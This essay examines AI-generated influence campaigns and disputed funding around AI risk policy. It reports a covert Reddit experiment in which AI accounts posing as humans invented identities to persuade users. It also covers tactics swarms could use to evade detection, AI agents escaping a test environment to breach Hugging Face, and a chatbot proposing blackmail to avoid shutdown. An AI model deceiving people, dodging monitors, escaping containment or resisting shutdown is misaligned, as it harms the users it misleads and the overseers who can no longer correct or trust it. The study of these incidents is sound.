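Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* describes another LLM-driven network on X that only replied to other users. Its accounts had an average of about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, and a typical post got a few dozen views. The accounts did not respond when anyone answered them, which saved the operators some work but made the accounts easier to recognise as fake.

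In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect later campaigns to avoid many of these mistakes. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal in different styles, adjust to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Such agents could vary their slang and posting times as well as their wording, which would defeat tests that look for accounts acting in unison. The paper mostly describes what existing technology makes possible and does not document a swarm with all these abilities.

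Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously look for clusters of accounts whose behaviour is unlikely to be independent, and for groups whose messages shift in the same direction. Some detection work already goes beyond matching posts by the minute. In *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook*, Yang, Paudel and colleagues (2025) look for unusual regularity in how fast and how often accounts share links, because operators can easily change the timing of posts. Schroeder's team expects attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements. They don't think detection can stop every campaign, so they see its purpose as making campaigns more expensive and riskier to run.

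### Covert AI accounts on Reddit

A covert AI campaign needs to reveal little about itself, as an experiment on Reddit showed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell users that they were talking to AI. In *How Far Did They Go*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

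For each post, LLMs wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge compared them and chose one. Software then posted it after a random delay. For some replies, another LLM first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers told at least some of the AI systems to ignore ethical concerns.

The experiment had already ended when the forum's moderators announced it to users on 26 April 2025. The researchers had contacted the moderators in March. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

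Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM to label the tactics in each comment. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnic background or an experience of trauma. It appealed to personal experience in about 65% and to outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75%. It disagreed with the user in some way in 93%, though it also conceded something in most comments. According to earlier studies of the forum, most human replies make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI's comments with human ones from the same discussions.

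Reddit users can award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their mind. The AI accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each, so they persuaded at least some people. These counts do not show whether the AI accounts did better than human users.

A test like Schoch's would probably have missed these accounts. They posted in 1,515 separate discussions, so two accounts rarely appeared in the same discussion, and the LLMs wrote a new comment each time. A text detector might have caught many of them, since the typical comment was 226 words long. But a flag alone would not have shown whether a trauma counsellor was invented or was a real person who had used ChatGPT to improve her wording.

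### Real people called bots

Detection can also mistake real people for bots and discredit them. In 2019, as the US government considered banning flavoured e-cigarettes, the Public Good Projects, a public health organisation, analysed about 1.3 million tweets about e-cigarettes or tobacco and concluded that nearly 80% were probably the work of bots "posing as passionate pro-vaping individuals". A draft of its report described five of these accounts as examples. Amelia Howard, a graduate student and vaping advocate, said that she knew or had met the people behind at least four of them, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*.

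The organisation left the five examples out of the published report. Joe Smyser, who defended the work, said this was because readers could still identify the accounts. He said his team had been looking for automation, so it could have flagged what he called a "cyborg", a real person's account set to repost certain hashtags.

That defence may justify calling the accounts automated, but it doesn't support the claim that they were posing as vapers. A person who vapes and automatically reposts messages about vaping has a real identity and a real opinion. Five accounts are too few to estimate the method's error rate, but the organisation presumably chose examples it considered clear.

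The overall figure of 80% may still have been roughly right as a measure of automation. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher whose own study had attributed about 70% of e-cigarette tweets to bots, told BuzzFeed News that it did not sound unreasonable. But he said nobody could take it at face value without a detailed description of the method. Some of the automated accounts belonged to shops announcing sales, which is advertising but does not necessarily involve a false identity.

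The accusation mattered because politicians were deciding whose views to take seriously. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could also make such accusations to discredit opponents. A regulator that checks identities when people submit comments has less need to guess from their posting habits whether they are real.

### Who paid, and which campaigns come to light

Detecting AI text does not reveal who paid for it. Coordination is slightly better evidence, because somebody may have organised it, but Alethea examined hundreds of accounts and could not identify who was behind them. In the consultation cases, evidence about sponsors came from sources such as small print, public records and a consultant who took credit for a campaign.

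AI companies can see more than outsiders when a campaign uses their services. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for comments blaming data centres for rising household electricity costs. Probably inauthentic accounts on X then posted the comments. OpenAI could see the users' instructions as well as the finished comments. A customer can still hide who is paying them, and a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record of its instructions with an AI company.

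Known campaigns are also a biased sample. Suppose there are 50 careless campaigns and 50 careful ones, and investigators find 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. They would know of 40 careless campaigns and 5 careful ones, and might conclude that nearly all campaigns are careless. A detector that worked well on those 45 could still miss most of the other 55.

The same bias affects the best evidence on coordination. Vargas and colleagues note that their data covered only campaigns Twitter had discovered, and that others were probably still running. Schoch's team used the same kind of data and acknowledges that Twitter may have found the campaigns with a similar method, which would inflate the 74% detection rate. To guard against this, they included a South Korean secret service campaign whose account names investigators had found on agents' laptops.

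Even for a known campaign, the number of accounts found can depend on who investigates. Alethea found at least 400 accounts in the network it studied, while The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that a separate investigation found more than 1,360 fake accounts supporting the same administration. It is unclear how much the two sets overlap. The Clemson network's low engagement is also weak evidence about undiscovered campaigns, although a very successful one would be more likely to attract attention.

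Researchers could avoid some of this bias by testing detectors on campaigns whose accounts they know from another source. The Reddit comments are useful because they came from a known set of AI accounts. A platform could mix them with older human comments from the same forum, then measure how many of the AI comments its detectors find and how many real people they flag by mistake.

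## Is doubt about AI risk being manufactured?

Some doubt about AI risk is manufactured. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include AI investors and OpenAI's president, has acknowledged that one of its contractors apparently used a largely AI-written news site. Its sister organisation spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit supporters it calls "grassroots". But many researchers sincerely doubt the most severe warnings about AI. Donors who fear advanced AI also pay for publicity, and some conceal their names.

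### A dispute with no settled answer

Doubt campaigns are easiest to recognise when specialists largely agree, as they eventually did about smoking. Specialists disagree about the most severe AI risks, such as people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Doll and Hill could count deaths among smokers, but no such AI catastrophe has ever happened, so researchers have to reason from theory and from the behaviour of existing systems. They reach very different conclusions.

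*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. They answered in late 2023, and most of the people invited did not reply, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion in the field and weak evidence of the true size of the risk.

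A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 111 AI experts fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the warnings. They may never have considered those ideas, or they may have seen too little merit in them to read further.

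The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one of the fullest sceptical positions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. They also distinguish capability from power. In their view, a very capable system can do great harm only if people give it the means, which they can limit with familiar methods such as monitoring and restricted access.

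Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can do serious damage through accidents and misuse, but they regard a catastrophe caused by an AI pursuing its own goals as speculative. They also object to confining powerful AI to a few organisations, arguing that this would concentrate power and leave society less able to recover when something goes wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed testing environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to the technology news site TNW. The breach weakens the assumption that ordinary containment will hold. A sceptic can answer that people recovered from it, as they do from other security failures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether future failures will stay small enough to learn from.

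In public, AI companies also behave differently from the tobacco companies. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The cigarette makers had agreed not to compete on safety. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, pledged to be more safety-conscious than their rivals, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes. But a company that issues a warning can still have executives or investors who pay to defeat regulation.

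### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen. Chen wanted comments for a story about a Tennessee AI bill, to appear in a publication called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the story's full title and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

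In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston found no trace of a Michael Chen connected with the site, Acutus. It had published 94 articles in under four months, without bylines or named editors, and described its work as independent reporting. The detector Pangram labelled 69% of the articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written.

Pangram can make mistakes, but the site's code, which anyone could inspect, supported its verdict. The code included a form for giving an AI system background material, with a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other fields referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". The site also exposed records of its automated editing. The typical article went through review in 44 seconds, and someone published it about 10 seconds later. The AI reviewer marked 42 articles as needing revision, but the operators published them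 anyway.

At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, took part. He wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he called a production of independent journalists. The site could gain credibility from a professor just by having software ask him for a quotation.

The evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes is president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Several Acutus articles favoured causes that Novus's clients support, and one quoted Hynes. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Super PACs are US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

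After Johnston published his findings, Leading the Future said that it had not known about the site and did not use it. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the group added that a third-party vendor appeared to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. The statement confirmed a connection that Johnston had only inferred, but left many other questions unanswered.

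| Claim about Acutus | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Detector results, site code and editing records | Shown |
| "Michael Chen" was software | No trace of him, an email flagged as AI-written, and code for an AI interviewer | Very likely |
| A contractor of Leading the Future used the site | The group's own statement | Acknowledged |
| Novus ran the site | Hynes's posts and the overlap with Novus's clients | Inferred |
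| Leading the Future ordered or knew of the articles | Shared arguments and business ties | Not shown. The group denies it |
| OpenAI paid for the site | Its president's donations to Leading the Future | Not shown |

In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". Only about 15% of the site's articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. Others favoured drug manufacturers, the cryptocurrency lobby, property trade groups or Republican Senate candidates. This range fits a public relations firm serving many clients better than a site built only for the AI industry.

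The evidence for a combination of synthetic text, a false identity and hidden sponsorship is stronger for Acutus than for any of the consultation cases. But Acutus had hardly any readers, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* describes it as a dismal failure that published nothing new after its exposure. An article can still do harm without an audience. One Acutus article attacked the AI safety campaigner John Sherman for remarks about people burning down data centres. Acutus reported that it had asked the clients of his video production firm whether they would go on working with him.

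The operators may also have wanted to reach AI models. The site gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to read it and included a file for LLMs that described it as independent journalism. Johnston did not test whether any chatbot repeated the site's articles.

### Paid influencers and advertised "grassroots"

Build American AI is a nonprofit connected to Leading the Future, and US law does not require it to name its donors. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies working for the nonprofit were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. She knew about the campaign because an agency had tried to recruit her. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged influencers to say that China's progress in AI could threaten American jobs, data privacy and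 national security.

Any deception in these videos lay in the sponsorship, if viewers mistook a paid message for the influencer's own opinion. The videos did not need AI-written text or invented people. By presenting Chinese AI as the main threat, the campaign could also make regulation that slows American companies look like the riskier choice without denying that AI is dangerous.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a wider set of promotions. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is the same industry critic that investigated Acutus. This investigation traced more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Their links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to the marketing company Urban Legend. Most of the posts disclosed no sponsor, although one was labeled an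 advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but they do not show who paid it. The articles did not all serve the same interest. Some promoted sales of Nvidia's chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign about the Chinese threat. Others attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", and three took a cautious view of AI.

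Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI also spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements that asked people for their contact details, then described the 500,000 or more who signed up as grassroots advocates. If nearly all of them came through the advertisements, each cost about a dollar. At that price, the chemical manufacturer in the earlier example could recruit 20,000 real names for between $20,000 and $24,000, well below the $73,000 estimated from Chen and colleagues' advertisement. However, people who give their contact details may not agree to sign a letter. Some may also have misunderstood the cause, because one advertisement said that Congress "must act now" while the group's template letter to legislators called for clearing away unnecessary regulations.

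Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as a fanatical opponent of AI and posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If an industry contractor ran that account, the contractor was inventing an extremist whom the industry could condemn. Obsolete relays the connection but does not explain how Lorenz and Johnston established it.

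### Is Leading the Future the voice of OpenAI?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI says he and his wife acted in a personal capacity, and that the company has not funded or directed the group. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set the group up but told *WIRED* that he was not involved in its day-to-day decisions.

Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, has complicated this account. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message in which he wrote that four entities funded him for the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, or he may have known of a payment that OpenAI denies. Financial records could settle the question, but Build American AI does not have to publish its donors.

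The distinction matters less to a politician whom Leading the Future might target. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the group wants. OpenAI can benefit from that impression without having ordered anything, so the benefit isn't evidence that it controls the group.

Most of the super PAC money went to elections, which is different from spreading doubt about AI risk. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and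 another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may obscure why the sponsor cares about a race, but they make no claim about the dangers of AI.

### The money behind the warnings

People who worry about advanced AI have built a publicity network of their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has funded 30 media projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. As with the political chatbots, the main expense was reaching an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit with similar aims, got only about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

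The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, trains people who already make online videos. Participants had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, including job losses and extinction. The organisers say in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first group produced more than 260 pieces, which received an estimated 7 million views. Afterwards, 60% of the participants received money or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. A creator hoping for such a contract has a reason to sound worried, even if nobody tells them what to say.

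Payment does not seem to have determined every creator's opinion. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The newspaper calls his episode a paid post but does not describe how clearly each creator labelled such videos.

Election money from supporters of AI safeguards has been harder to trace than their opponents' money. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports safeguards, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its affiliated super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future, an opposing group, named all the donors to its super PAC. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections, but a large gift can still cover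 a group's other costs and free up its other money for campaigning.

Other donors pay for journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, *TIME* and *The Guardian*. It says that a significant part of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer is a Tarbell project, and readers should know this when it reports on the industry's super PACs. However, Transformer's article on Public First Action also criticised people on its funders' side of the dispute, which a publication taking direction from its funders would have been unlikely to do.

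A more serious charge concerns Humans First, a group that appeals to conservatives who distrust AI companies. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* says that two employees of the Center for AI Safety set it up without announcing that they worked there. If the centre also directed or paid for the group while it presented itself as independent, that would be astroturfing by the definition used for industry. Incorporation papers could confirm who founded the group, but they would not show that its members are insincere. The Dossier also has a stake in the dispute, because it is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, whom Model Republic identifies as an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-administration group that conceals its donors.

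The largest published figure is the least useful because it doesn't estimate what anyone spends on persuading people that AI is dangerous. It comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by Bull Moose Project, a political group that supports the Trump administration. The report adds $5.9 billion that it says donors have spent to $37.8 billion that they have pledged, so pledges make up about 86% of the total. It also describes much of the money as going to left-of-centre causes in general.

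### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known version of the charge against these donors in 2025, when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) gives the alleged size of the plot as $1 billion. Sacks later launched an AI super PAC.

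He is right that wealthy donors pay for warnings about AI, but that doesn't show that the warnings explain AI's unpopularity. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Sledge attributes the hostility towards AI super PACs in 2026 largely to data centres and jobs. A campaign about extinction could hardly have caused most of that hostility, although some of the same donors also pay for videos about work.

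Sacks and his allies also suspect a commercial motive, since strict rules might favour Anthropic. There is some basis for this, because some safety donors could gain from the success of the companies they warn about. Moskovitz and another large safety donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that he expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

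That interest could equally push them the other way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises its safety practices, worries that many safety advocates are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt those companies. An investor in Anthropic has a reason to support rules that burden its competitors, but also a reason to oppose the halt to AI development that some groups in this movement want.

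In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Obsolete replies that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views on X in a day. This is a weak defence, because a planned announcement can still spread by itself, but the number of views isn't evidence of planning either. Sacks's claim needs more direct evidence, such as a payment or messages arranging the resignation.

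### Judging the conduct of each side

The four signs of manufactured doubt can help here even though the experts disagree, because the signs concern how people handle evidence, not who turns out to be right.

Acutus shows the clearest signs of having fixed its conclusions in advance. It had a title for the Tennessee story before Calvin had answered any questions, and its editing system did not stop articles that failed their own review. Build American AI's agencies also approached influencers with a message already chosen. On the safety side, a sponsored ControlAI video starts from the view that advanced AI is a grave danger. The Frame Fellowship prescribed a subject but left the conclusion open, at least formally.

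An organisation can also reach a conclusion more easily if it looks for only one kind of evidence. Jeffrey Ladish, who formerly worked at Anthropic, founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. Its demonstrations can be sound, but even many of them would not show how often AI systems behave well. Regulators need both kinds of evidence, just as they would if a manufacturer set up a laboratory to show that its chemical was safe.

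Both networks conceal some funding. Build American AI hides its donors and presents people it recruited through advertising as a grassroots movement, while Public First Action passes money from anonymous donors into elections. The Acutus operation went further by hiding its owner and apparently inventing its reporter. No similar case on the safety side is as well documented, although the industry's critics have probably investigated its contractors more thoroughly than anyone neutral has investigated the critics' contractors.

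There is little public evidence that either network has suppressed research. AI companies are better placed to do so because they can study systems that no outsider has seen. But they have published findings that embarrass them. Anthropic reported an experiment in which its chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Obsolete thinks OpenAI was fairly open about the attack on Hugging Face because hiding it would have turned employees against the company. Readers can't tell from these disclosures what the companies left out, but the tobacco companies suppressed findings of this kind.

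The hardest thing to judge is whether any evidence would change a person's position. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10%, reaching 2030 without one will not prove them wrong, since they thought that 90% likely. A sceptic can likewise dismiss each incident as too small to matter. Both could make predictions that can be checked sooner, such as whether AI agents will escape their restrictions more or less often as developers improve the controls, and how quickly organisations will let AI make important decisions without review.

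By these standards, Acutus looks like part of a doubt campaign, and some of Build American AI's publicity has features of one. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't look like part of one, because they signed it and gave reasons that anyone can check against events. Their conclusion being useful to a lobbyist is not evidence that they reached it dishonestly, and the same applies to a researcher whose warnings suit Anthropic.

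### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), published before most of these groups existed, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare how large technology companies and tobacco companies fund universities. They argue that both fund academic research to look socially responsible, to influence what universities do and what scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics who can speak for them. Of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading universities, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

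The comparison describes fairly well how industry money reaches academics. It is much weaker evidence that funding distorts findings, because Abdalla and Abdalla counted who received funding and did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions. The review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal did look at conclusions. A similar study of AI could compare how often papers with and without industry funding report dangerous behaviour in the same systems.

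Computer scientists can also object that they have few alternatives to industry support. Modern AI research often needs computing power that universities cannot afford, so an independent test may depend on a company's money or equipment. By contrast, researchers could usually study lung cancer without a tobacco company's grant. This dependence makes industry support for AI research easier to defend, but it also gives companies more influence over which tests take place.

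It is unclear which way industry money would bias research on the most severe AI risks. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Ladish all worked for AI companies and now warn about the technology. A company that describes its systems as dangerously powerful may also attract investors who notice only the power. Tobacco company funding nearly always favoured one answer, but a researcher funded by an AI company might feel pressure to play down a danger, exaggerate future abilities, or both.

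The closest resemblance to tobacco is in the layers of organisations between sponsors and the public. AI money now passes through nonprofits, consultants and their subcontractors, as tobacco money did through front groups and a law firm. When Acutus came to light, Leading the Future could say that it had not known what a vendor was doing, which may well be true. Such arrangements protect a sponsor from blame for a contractor's misconduct, whether or not the sponsor is honest.

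There is no AI equivalent yet of the internal documents that proved tobacco executives knew their public denials were false. Some leaders of AI companies say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, which makes it harder to accuse them of that kind of fraud. Their warnings also make it odd for their colleagues to fund attacks on people who say the same thing.

### Making a risk look larger

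AI-generated campaigns can exaggerate a danger as easily as they can deny one. One example is the comments about data centres and electricity bills that OpenAI found on X and attributed to covert operators in China. OpenAI said the operators were trying to exploit Americans' existing worries about energy prices and local disruption. OpenAI builds data centres, so it benefits when opposition to them looks foreign. However, it reported finding no meaningful spread beyond the network's own activity and acknowledged that some of the beliefs the operators exploited were sincere. A politician who cited the case to dismiss a real resident's complaint would be misusing it.

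People can exaggerate AI risk openly and with true statements. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, said at the Berkeley event that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. This kind of selective sharing can make the evidence seem more alarming than the whole paper would, because the title stresses the most frightening part.

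The large persuasion experiments were not designed to measure whether AI can change people's minds about the risks of AI. They suggest that it could, since many people are unfamiliar with the subject and both sides have plenty of facts to cite. But people might also discount what a chatbot says about AI risk, whichever side it takes, because they see it as an interested party. Participants did much the same when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them of a chatbot's political bias.

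Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to an AI that argues either that the danger is overstated or that it is understated, and telling half of each group which company made the system. They would measure participants' estimates of the danger and their support for a specific rule. Debriefing would be difficult because, although a second AI could correct the false claims after the conspiracy experiments, nobody can tell participants the true chance of an AI catastrophe. The researchers could correct factual errors and show everyone the best case for the other side, then check whether the two groups' estimates converged.

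## Which measures help readers resist?

Warnings about intent have the clearest effect on AI persuasion. A chatbot persuades people about half as much when they learn that it is trying to change their minds, or merely that chatbots can be instructed to do so. Telling them only that they are talking to an AI makes almost no difference. Older measures, developed against human-written climate and vaccine denial, have been tested in more trials, but their effects are mostly small or short-lived. Researchers usually measured effects within minutes, and none of the main trials tested AI-written doubt about a technical risk.

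### Inoculation against climate denial

Inoculation is modeled on vaccination. People first learn that someone may try to mislead them, then see a weakened example of the trick and an explanation of what is wrong with it. When someone later tries the trick on them, they should have a counterargument ready.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tested this against a real petition. Its website claims that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement denying that there is evidence of catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide. In the experiment, 2,167 Americans estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, both before and after reading one or more messages.

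| What participants read | Change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (a word puzzle) | +0.4 points |
| A statement that 97% of climate scientists agree | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% statement, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The 97% statement, a short warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% statement, a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the whole effect of the 97% statement. The short warning, which said that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided, preserved about a third of that effect. The detailed warning preserved about two thirds. It also said that some signatures were fraudulent, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science.

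However, the warnings also repeated that there is hardly any disagreement among climate scientists. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, reports the objection that some of the effect attributed to inoculation in studies like this may come from the consensus message.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) showed Americans a news article that set mainstream climate scientists against contrarian ones, as though the field were evenly split. Readers estimated scientific agreement at 63.5% on average, compared with 68.9% in a group that did not see the article. Another group first read how the tobacco industry had staged a similar debate to confuse the public, and its average estimate was 70.0%. The explanation therefore offset the article's effect without giving any figure for the consensus, but it hardly changed support for climate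 policy.

A harder test, with 6,816 people in 12 countries, had much weaker results. All participants except one control group read 20 real tweets attacking climate science or policy. Some first read one of six short inoculations, which stressed, for example, the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of climate scientists or the importance of accuracy. Without inoculation, the tweets lowered people's positive feelings about climate action by 0.33 standard deviations and led them to do less of a tedious task that paid for trees to be planted.

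None of the six inoculations protected people's feelings, climate beliefs or behaviour by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest effect the study was designed to look for. The accuracy message made people slightly better at telling true climate statements from false ones. After the first tweet alone, five of the six inoculated groups felt more positive about climate action than the group without inoculation. This comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that the inoculations gave some protection, which was too weak to last through repeated messages. That makes inoculation less promising as a defence against AI, since an LLM can write a twentieth version of a message as easily as the first. The inoculations were short texts that people read passively, and videos or games might work better.

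### Does inoculation make people distrust everything?

A measure that made people suspicious of all information would help a doubt campaign, which only has to make people unsure. Researchers therefore have to test both how well people tell true claims from false ones and how readily they call any claim false.

Suppose someone rejects 5 of 10 false posts and 2 of 10 true ones before playing an educational game. If they reject 8 false posts and 2 true ones afterward, they have become better at spotting falsehoods. If they instead reject 7 false posts and 4 true ones, they have mostly become more suspicious. Both outcomes would count as a success in a study that showed them only false posts.

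Bad News is a popular online game intended to help people recognise fake news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that players became more inclined to rate posts as false but little, if at all, better at telling true posts from false ones. A re-analysis of five earlier data sets had suggested the same.

*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) then re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* quotes its conclusion that this happened without making people generally more distrustful. The meta-analysis covers far more data than the critical analyses, although van der Linden, who led the petition experiment, co-wrote it.

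*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, an earlier analysis of 42 studies, is also reassuring. Inoculation lowered people's credibility ratings of false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real information by 0.20. But 35 of the 42 studies measured the effect immediately after the inoculation.

Some evidence suggests that the protection lasts longer. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, describes full protection against climate misinformation after a week's delay. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, puts the duration at a week or more, or three months or more with reminders (boosters). It also notes that few field studies exist. In one, YouTube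 videos helped viewers recognise manipulative techniques, but the researchers did not measure whether viewers shared less misinformation.

Some other common measures seem to reduce false beliefs but can also make people more sceptical of accurate information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found this for fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

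Inoculation can also help people recognise exaggerated dangers. *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) tested it on 521 people who then saw posts portraying climate change in extreme terms. Inoculated participants found those posts 0.68 standard deviations more manipulative and did not become similarly suspicious of other posts. The effect did not depend on participants' politics.

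### Telling people what scientists agree on

A consensus message gives the share of specialists who accept a finding. It directly contradicts the claim that experts are divided, and readers can use it without understanding the science.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gave some of its 10,527 participants the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The table gives the message's effects in standard deviations, compared with a control message.

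| Outcome | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02, with weak evidence that there was no effect |

A longer version, which added that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, worked no better. Participants had already estimated scientific agreement at about 85%, which left limited room for improvement. Most were city dwellers with degrees, so less informed people might respond more strongly.

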